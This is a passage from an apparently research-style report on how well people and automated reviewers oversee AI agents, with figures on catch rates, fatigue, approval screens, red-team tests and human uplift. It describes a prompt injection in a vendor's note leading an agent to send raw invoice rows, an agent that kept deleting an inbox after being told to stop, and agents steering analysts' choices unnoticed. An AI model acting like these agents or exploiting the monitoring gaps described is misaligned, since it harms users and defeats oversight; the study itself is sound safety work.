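People and the automated reviewer together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the reviewer alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a person checking after the reviewer adds even less protection than people's overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

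Some features of the trial probably made people look worse than they are at work. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas an engineer looking at her own customer table might read more carefully. The planted commands also didn't match what the agent was really doing, so a tester who had followed the work and knew the next step was harmless may have taken the command for a glitch. Other features probably made the testers look better than they are at work. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were blatant, while many of an agent's real mistakes look like ordinary work.

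Anthropic was also promoting a product, and its article doesn't list the commands or report how often the automated reviewer blocked safe ones. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, an outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and selective presentation is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap.

If the human catch rate of 13.6% is roughly right for ordinary users, prompts to approve individual commands justify very little reduction in a risk estimate. Even when a person reviews every command, that rate removes only 13.6% of the expected harm. If a company gave its agent wider access because a person was approving each command, a 16% rise in the expected number of harmful attempts would cancel the benefit.

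### Fatigue and overconfidence

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This drop matches predictions by Bainbridge and by Mitchell and colleagues. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

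Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command when they were not yet tired. Most people seem to have the habit of approving prompts before they start.

People's own accounts suggest much better supervision. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, 70.1% of survey respondents reported paying close attention to permissions. However, they weren't the people in Anthropic's trial, and someone can read a prompt closely without understanding it, as many prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall under both). For example,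 a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. We can't calculate a catch rate from these reports because they leave out cases where a user stopped the damage in time.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured confidence and success in the same people. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills build six small functions with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

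Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%). They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). For 34 of the 43 missed defects that they rated, they put their confidence at four or five out of five. An organization that asked its reviewers how sure they were would therefore have learned little about which code was faulty. Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on the ones they missed, although fixing a defect also takes time.

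More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company can't assume that its heaviest users of agents are its best supervisors. Ma and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, in which 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less of it so that they could break the task down and scrutinize the agent's output.

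### What helps people notice

The detection rates in *Looks Fine to Me* are much higher than 13.6%, but participants reviewed a short piece of code with plenty of time, and a third of the tasks had a silent defect. People may look harder when faults turn up often. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the eleven tasks came from only six people, and across all tasks it made no difference whether the visible failure came before or after the silent defect. If the effect is real, it fades quickly, so planting an occasional error probably wouldn't keep reviewers alert for long.

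Better information helps reviewers more reliably. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt shows no sign of a problem. To notice it, the reviewer would have to connect the attachment with a step several actions earlier.

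They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
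| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen described the combined effect in one sentence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that was allowed. Every fact on the screen was also in the log, so comparing the two isolates the effect of organizing the evidence.

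Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's separate effect is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

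In ordinary use, where harmful actions are rare, even the best screen would lead reviewers to refuse many harmless actions for each harmful one they stopped. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 and performed as people did with the consequence summary would have about a three in four chance of stopping the harmful one, but would also refuse about 142 harmless ones and spend more than nine hours deciding. Reviewers would be unlikely to keep this up for long, and the catch rate would probably fall as they tired.

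A summary can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record of the agent's steps and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The new display put green ticks beside requirements that the agent had judged to be met, even where it was mistaken,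 and the researchers suspect that the ticks added to the false confidence.

People may stop more harmful actions if they are sent fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) demonstrates for coding agents that, if each request tires the reviewer, safety is highest when the agent sends a person only some of its actions. As a rough illustration based on the tester trial, suppose people catch 5% of harmful actions when they review everything and 17% when they review only the riskiest fifth. If that fifth contains 90% of the harmful actions, reviewing it alone stops about 15% of all harmful actions, three times as many as full review. This requires some way to pick out the riskiest fifth, and 15% is still low.

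### Choices with no wrong answer

An agent can also influence its user without making a mistake. For example, an analyst judging whether an advisory programme helped farmers could reasonably measure either crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating cost. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who really makes such choices. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend either rolling out the programme or discontinuing it.

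In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each analyst faced five decisions: which outcome to measure, which method of comparison to use, which farms to cover, how to weight them, and what to recommend. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

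On the four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. If the lean had made no difference, they would have matched it about half the time. Switching the lean, which was set by a coin flip, changed the chance that they chose a given option by 72 percentage points. The lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069), but by then the earlier choices had shaped the results. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

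When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager reading their explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had decided.

The trial doesn't measure a catch rate, because it contained no dangerous actions or errors to catch. Going along with a well-argued, defensible suggestion is a reasonable way to work. The trial is indirectly relevant to risk, because an agent that consistently leaned in a direction its user wouldn't want could have a large effect through choices that each look fine. No permission prompt would flag any of them.

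People also follow AI advice that is plainly wrong, at least on hard questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. With AI available they almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes helped, but participants still declined far less often than people who had no AI. The experiments tested advice on questions rather than commands from an agent, but they suggest that higher stakes would improve the result of the tester trial without solving the problem.

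### Plans and interruptions

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it shouldn't be judged by single commands, because people sensibly ignore small steps and save their attention for the direction of the work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and experienced users interrupt more often than beginners. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as already under strain and lists alternatives, including plan review, flags on irreversible actions and ways to redirect an agent mid-task.

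Some corrections are clearly better made when reviewing a plan than when reviewing individual commands. In the earlier example of the customer database, the engineer could save the old name column only because the plan listed its deletion in one line. She might never have seen the deletion among fifty commands.

But users also reject safe plans that they don't want, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones. Testing the reply properly would require planting harmful steps in plans, at the same low frequency as in the tester trial, and counting how many of them users remove. None of the experiments described here did this.

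A user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. Similarly, in the invoice example, a plan to reconcile the invoices and send the totals would have been acceptable, and the agent departed from it only after reading the vendor's note. A sensible plan may even make people less vigilant. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. Of the three experimental displays, the flowchart put the most emphasis on the overall process, and participants found the fewest errors with it.

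The trial with the analysts counts against the reply too. People are supposed to keep high-level decisions for themselves, such as what to measure and which farms to include, but the analysts followed the agent on these 86% of the time. They might have resisted more if the agent's option had been bad rather than defensible. Still, moving supervision to a higher level doesn't by itself make people independent of the agent.

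To interrupt an agent, a person must notice the problem in time and have a control that works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which an agent running on OpenClaw began mass-deleting a user's Gmail inbox and continued even after the user noticed and repeatedly told it to stop. Slow tasks with visible progress are much easier to interrupt. An engineer has minutes to stop a migration script that makes the checkout page hang, but she can't interrupt a command that deletes a table in under a second.

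So the reply is partly right. People probably correct an agent's aims better than its commands. Correcting its aims makes the agent more useful and prevents some accidents, but some other control must catch the errors that arise during execution.

### How well automated reviewers do

Companies increasingly use a model as that control. Besides the tester trial, Anthropic studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with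 the automated reviewer.

This is consistent with the automated reviewer preventing harm but doesn't prove that it did. Automated review wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and they may have given their agents different work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users who follow that advice put their most dangerous jobs into the manual group, which would produce a gap in production-level harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

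Another problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged sessions with the automated reviewer at 2.6 times the rate of the other group, perhaps because a blocked command looks suspicious, the rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both groups. The grader was also a model. If it tended to overlook the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer, it would have rated some of the harm that the reviewer missed as mild.

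Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by spending two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the findings to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. The ordinary rate isn't necessarily lower, though, since the reviewer missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in the tester trial.

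In another test, the company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read, trying each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automated review on. But across Anthropic's latest models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with permission checks bypassed, so there were few attacks left for the reviewer to stop. Review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

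All of these tests concern actions that are obviously dangerous or were designed as attacks. Models do much worse at finding decisions that a particular user would want to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, AgentMonBench, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. In one part, they delete requirements from a task document and ask a model which behaviours in the finished software the document no longer covers. In another, they make small changes to a program so that it no longer matches its documentation but still passes its tests, for instance by replacing an exact comparison of answers with a looser one.

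The third part uses 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The model sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that needed checking. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session risks deleting data that the user wanted to keep. Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. Sun and colleagues then organized the evidence for the models into a graph that links what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. Seven of the eight scores rose, but the best was only 0.52.

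The two kinds of test differ in more than difficulty, so 89% and 0.51 can't be compared directly. The contrast still makes sense. A model can recognize a command that wipes a disk from the command alone, but to know that a particular user needs certain data, it has to work out what she wants from a long record, and she may never have written it down.

### What oversight means when a model does it

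So far, oversight has meant oversight by a person. When an automated reviewer checks each command, the person only chooses the setting, writes rules, answers the few requests that still reach her and looks at the result. She may well be safer than before. The tester trial suggests that most users would lose very little by giving up their approval prompts. But automated review protects against different things than a person's approval does.

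Anthropic describes three actions that Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped inside the company: publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed, killing processes across about two thousand computing units, and taking full administrative control when the job needed only read access to billing. Almost any employer would want these actions stopped. But the reviewer could miss an agent quietly changing how a study measures success, because the developer decides in advance what counts as dangerous, and users can add rules only for problems they have thought of.

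Human and model reviewers also fail in different patterns. When 1,053 people review commands, their mistakes are mostly independent, but when one model reviews every user's commands, any type of command it misses gets through everywhere, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. A fix to the model also reaches every user, as the work with Apollo illustrates, and there is no comparable way to update the habits of a million engineers.

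Checking an agent's actions is easier to hand to an automated reviewer than responsibility for them. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that effective oversight requires people to understand the system, see what it is doing, control it and be able to intervene in time. People who can't do these things can end up as "liability sponges", blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent. This was already true of a user clicking through her hundredth approval prompt. With an automated reviewer, she may never see the command at all, but she may still have to answer to her employer if it deletes a database table. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which stops an action, from governance, which makes an organization answer for it. An automated reviewer can stop an action, but someone still has to keep the records, investigate failures and decide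 who is liable for them.

Automated review has one clear advantage over human supervision for risk estimates, which is that it's easier to include in tests. An evaluator can't hire a thousand engineers to supervise every new model, but she can run the same tasks with and without an automated reviewer, as Trajectory Labs did. Evaluators therefore don't have to leave this protection out, and developers who rely on it in use can publish both results.

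## Whether people extend what an agent can do

People stop few of the dangerous commands they see, but they can still help an agent with its work. The engineer with the customer database might approve every command without reading it and still tell the agent about the finance report. Her help can make the agent more capable even if her supervision doesn't make it safer, so researchers have to measure the two effects separately.

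To relate autonomous evaluations to supervised use, we need to compare an agent working with a person to the same agent working alone. Most studies instead measure uplift, which compares people with and without AI. The two comparisons can give opposite results. An amateur with a chess engine plays far better than he would without it, but if he sometimes overrules the engine, he may play worse than it would alone. Complementarity requires a gain on both comparisons, meaning that the person and the agent do better together than either does alone.

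### Teams in the older experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

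One of the experiments gave people advice from an AI that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People alone classified 81% of bird images correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. If the mistakes of people and AI were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so both tasks left plenty of room for a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when to trust it.

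If agents follow the same pattern, tests without people understate performance under supervision on tasks that people still do better, and overstate it on tasks that the agent already does better. The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the kind of task. It was a loss on decision tasks, which required choosing between fixed options, and an average gain of 0.19 on tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image. That gain is based on 34 results and could be zero, though it differs significantly from the loss on decision tasks.

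The experiments only loosely resemble how agents work. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, whereas an agent does most of the work. Only three experiments divided the job between people and the AI beforehand. These showed a gain on average, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues also needed scores for people alone and AI alone, so they left out tasks that either could do only with the other's help. Those are the tasks where a person would extend an agent's abilities most.

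Later work has examined when teams do gain. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a second party helps only by contributing information the first hasn't already used. In its medical example, a vision model estimates from an X-ray whether a patient has a heart problem, and a clinician also has a written report and the patient's history. An explanation of the model's estimate mostly repeats information the model has already used, which may be why explanations made no significant difference in the meta-analysis.

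Guo and colleagues therefore trained a language model to pick out findings in the report that would improve the decision beyond what the X-ray estimate allows. For the medical task, they only interviewed two doctors about the findings. In controlled studies on other tasks, the approach improved people's decisions in content moderation and a model's decisions in paper reviewing. A person's contribution can shrink when the missing information is written down somewhere, because a model can then supply it. The engineer's knowledge of the finance report would still be valuable because it appears nowhere in the code.

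### Developers with and without AI

METR's best-known trial found negative uplift from AI. In 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

This result doesn't fully fit the meta-analysis, because the developers had far more knowledge of their code than the AI had and still took longer when they used it. But the trial measured time, and someone who makes good use of an AI's suggestions may still spend longer writing prompts, waiting and checking than the suggestions save.

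METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results are unreliable. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Those ten now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

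The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another developer completed none of the tasks he had been randomly assigned to do without AI.

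In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take him ten hours by hand. AI saves him nothing on eight of them and nine hours on each of the other two, cutting his total from 100 hours to 82. If he keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR (2026) thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made the selection worse. Some developers worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

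A newer design doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them all the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model alone. This result comes from a pilot with a single task, and script speed is unusually easy to measure.

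These designs produce different estimates of what AI adds to a person's work, and none of them measures how the agents would have performed alone.

### What experts bring to a coding session

Records of ordinary use give some idea of what people contribute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

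A model also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The rating is task-specific, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. Claude took about five actions in response to a typical novice's prompt and about twelve in response to an expert's, so experts got more unsupervised work from each instruction.

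Users with more expertise also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

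The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software, but expertise may not have caused the whole difference. The model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A user may therefore look less expert because the session went badly. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

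Still, the gap after trouble is roughly what we would expect if people rescue failing work, as in the earlier calculation of rescued steps. We can't get the rescue rate from it, because every session had a user. Some novices may have steered Claude away from a solution it would have found alone.

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate expertise, and deep expertise added little. A background in software also made only a modest difference. People in software jobs had verified success in 34% of code-producing sessions, compared with 29% for others. A fraudster who understands payment systems reasonably well but can't program might get most of the benefit that an expert would. Evaluators could miss this if they recruit only novices, and might be looking for the wrong skill if they recruit only programmers.

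### Varying the amount of help

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison needed for risk estimates, because it tests one agent with different amounts of human help. The agent had to create a benchmark for other research agents. It proposed ten tasks, several models tried to solve them, and the agent revised the tasks, for ten rounds. Lower scores for the solvers counted as better work, because a good benchmark is hard. Broken tasks also lower scores, so a model acting as a judge rejected benchmarks that were incorrect, infeasible or otherwise unsound.

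The experiment had four levels of human involvement:

1. Nobody gave any direction, and the agent chose the subject itself.
2. A person described the purpose of the benchmark in one sentence.
3. A person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material.
4. A person did all of that and also told the agent what to change between rounds.

One of the benchmarks tests whether an AI system can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. The solvers' scores on it, out of 100, were as follows, with the agent's unaided benchmark in the first row:

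| Human help | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The single sentence made almost no difference for two of the four solvers, but the detailed help lowered every score by at least 30 points. The tasks were hard for more than just the models the agent was working with, since scores also fell for Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, which took no part in choosing which version to keep. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas already shown to fail, detailed help mattered less for Claude Opus 5, which scored 84.4 with it and 90.7 with the one-sentence version.

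To test help during the work, Li and colleagues made two copies of a run that had stalled after five rounds. In one copy, a person gave the agent three instructions about how to build the tasks, such as using complete source files instead of excerpts. The other copy continued without help. The best benchmark from the guided copy was harder than the best from the unguided copy. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on it, compared with 88.1 on the unguided one, and Nemotron scored 48.8, compared with 83.8.

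This is good evidence that a few specific instructions can take an agent well past the point where it gets stuck. The size of the effect is much less certain. The unaided result comes from one run on a subject the agent chose, and the split happened only once. The detailed specification also came with hand-picked sources, so some of the improvement may be due to the sources rather than the instructions. Muse Spark was also the agent, one of the solvers and the judge, so it could have approved flaws that another model would have flagged.

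The well-specified tasks in METR's suite already give the agent something close to the third level of help. An autonomous evaluation on these tasks leaves out the help that people give during the work, but it includes much of what they would contribute by setting the task well. It could therefore underestimate what an agent can do with an attentive supervisor and overestimate what the same agent can do when given only a vague one-sentence instruction.

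### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released in November, OpenAI estimated that its own researchers' agents, without human intervention, completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

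The averages cover very different kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A supervisor could help much more with the coding than with most of the checks.

The 46% figure excludes tasks that agents finished with help, so it can't by itself show how much the help contributed. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some indication. It reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An evaluator who counted only unaided successes would therefore have missed more than half of the successes on tasks of that length.

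The interventions did not necessarily double the success rate. A researcher may step in on a task the agent would have finished anyway, either to save ten minutes or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to withhold help from randomly selected tasks and see how many still succeeded. The figures also rely on a model's judgment of the outcomes and leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

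"Unaided" also covers only the work after a researcher hands over the task, so an agent that finishes half its tasks alone still depends on someone to choose good ones. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced.

### Novices in biology

For biological misuse, researchers mostly ask how much AI helps someone with little training. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts using the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three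 of them.

A ratio like 4.16 needs careful reading, because it could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or one from 20% to 83%. The study also tested the models alone, which most uplift trials don't do, and they often did better than the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices weren't getting the best results the models could produce.

For tasks of this kind, testing the model alone would often have given a safe upper limit on what a novice could do with it. The limit might not hold for better-trained users, who could ask better questions or notice wrong answers. The result matches the older meta-analysis, in which people working with an AI that was better than they were did worse than the AI alone.

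Laboratory work is different, because a language model can't handle equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together stand in for a longer procedure. Half could use language models, and half could use only the internet. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers registered their plan before the trial began.

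Very few novices completed the core sequence of tasks, and the models made no significant difference. With models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% without. There were only about four successes in one group and five in the other, so the trial had less than an even chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. Novices with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4 times. Its interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is compatible with a small loss or a large gain.

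The two studies suggest very different levels of danger, but they don't contradict each other. Models were good at answering questions about biology, but their answers weren't enough to make most novices competent at laboratory work. A developer who relied only on question-answering tests would probably overestimate what a novice could carry out with a model from 2025. The laboratory result may no longer hold, because those models are more than a year old. It also doesn't apply to people who already have laboratory skills and lack only some piece of knowledge.

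### When a person helps and when a person gets in the way

Most of these results make sense if we separate the mistakes a person corrects from the ones she introduces. Let *q* be the share of tasks the agent gets right alone. The person then repairs a share *f* of the agent's failures and spoils a share *s* of its successes:

$$\text{success with a person} = q + (1 - q)f - qs$$

A hypothetical reviewer repairs 40% of an agent's failures and spoils 10% of its successes. If the agent alone succeeds 60% of the time, she raises its success rate to 70%. If it succeeds 95% of the time, she lowers the rate to 87.5% with the same skill. She lowers the success rate whenever the agent alone succeeds more than 80% of the time, because she then spoils more tasks than she repairs.

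People help most when *s* is close to zero, which happens when they can see whether a change made things better and undo it if it didn't. If the engineer suggests a different way to copy the customer names and the tests then fail, she can restore the earlier version. People in the hotel review experiment had no such check, so when they overruled a correct answer, the error remained.

People also have an advantage when the goal is ambiguous. The engineer probably knows where her company wants its single-name customers, and the agent can't learn that from the data. The same probably applies to the planning decisions that Claude Code's users kept for themselves, although a user can understand a goal perfectly and still choose a bad plan.

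A person tends to make an agent's results worse when the agent is already better than she is at the task, when mistakes are hard to see, and when she has the final say. Working together can also take longer, as METR's developers found, even if the work turns out just as well. The delay matters little for work with no deadline, but an agent that has to get through a network before anyone notices the attack might do better without a person slowing it down.

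Some kinds of misuse give clear feedback. An attacker finds out quickly whether a stolen password works, so he can try his own ideas and fall back on the agent's if they fail. In the espionage campaign described earlier, the operators could also discard findings that Claude had made up. Failures in laboratory work often appear later and don't show which step caused them, which may be one reason why the novices gained so little. A developer who made the same allowance for human help in both kinds of misuse would probably misjudge the risk of at least one.

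### Why the results age

Studies of people working with AI take months to run, and the models change in the meantime. In METR's first trial, AI slowed the whole group of developers by an estimated 19%. In the second, it sped up the ten developers who had also taken part in the first by an estimated 18%, though the confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly. Li and colleagues expect the pattern in their results to change as models get stronger.

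The formula suggests that as *q* rises on a given task, a person has less to repair and an unskilled helper becomes a burden. Models are also taking over some of the help that people provide. In the benchmark experiment, the judge detected that answers had leaked into files the solvers could read. The scores alone couldn't reveal this fault, and a human colleague might otherwise have had to find it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

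Users' expertise still improves the results, at least in Anthropic's records. The company suggests watching for a decline in this effect, which would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgment themselves. Tests without people would then be a better guide to supervised use.

But people also respond to better agents by giving them harder work. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, a larger share than they had finished of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. A researcher who used to help agents finish three-hour tasks can now spend the same effort on six-hour tasks, where agents still often fail. Although her help now makes less difference on three-hour tasks, it may make as much difference on six-hour tasks as it once did on the shorter ones.

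To measure how far people extend what an agent can do, evaluators therefore need tasks slightly beyond what it can do alone. The agent may finish nearly all of last year's tasks, in which case a person will appear to add nothing. The comparison will also show no difference if the tasks are so hard that both the agent and the team fail, as nearly everyone did in the laboratory trial.

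## Whether misconduct seen in tests recurs in use

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an agent attempts harm as often in use as it does in tests. If that is wrong, the risk estimate would be wrong even if supervision were measured perfectly, because the starting rate (*p* in the earlier formula) comes from unsupervised test runs.

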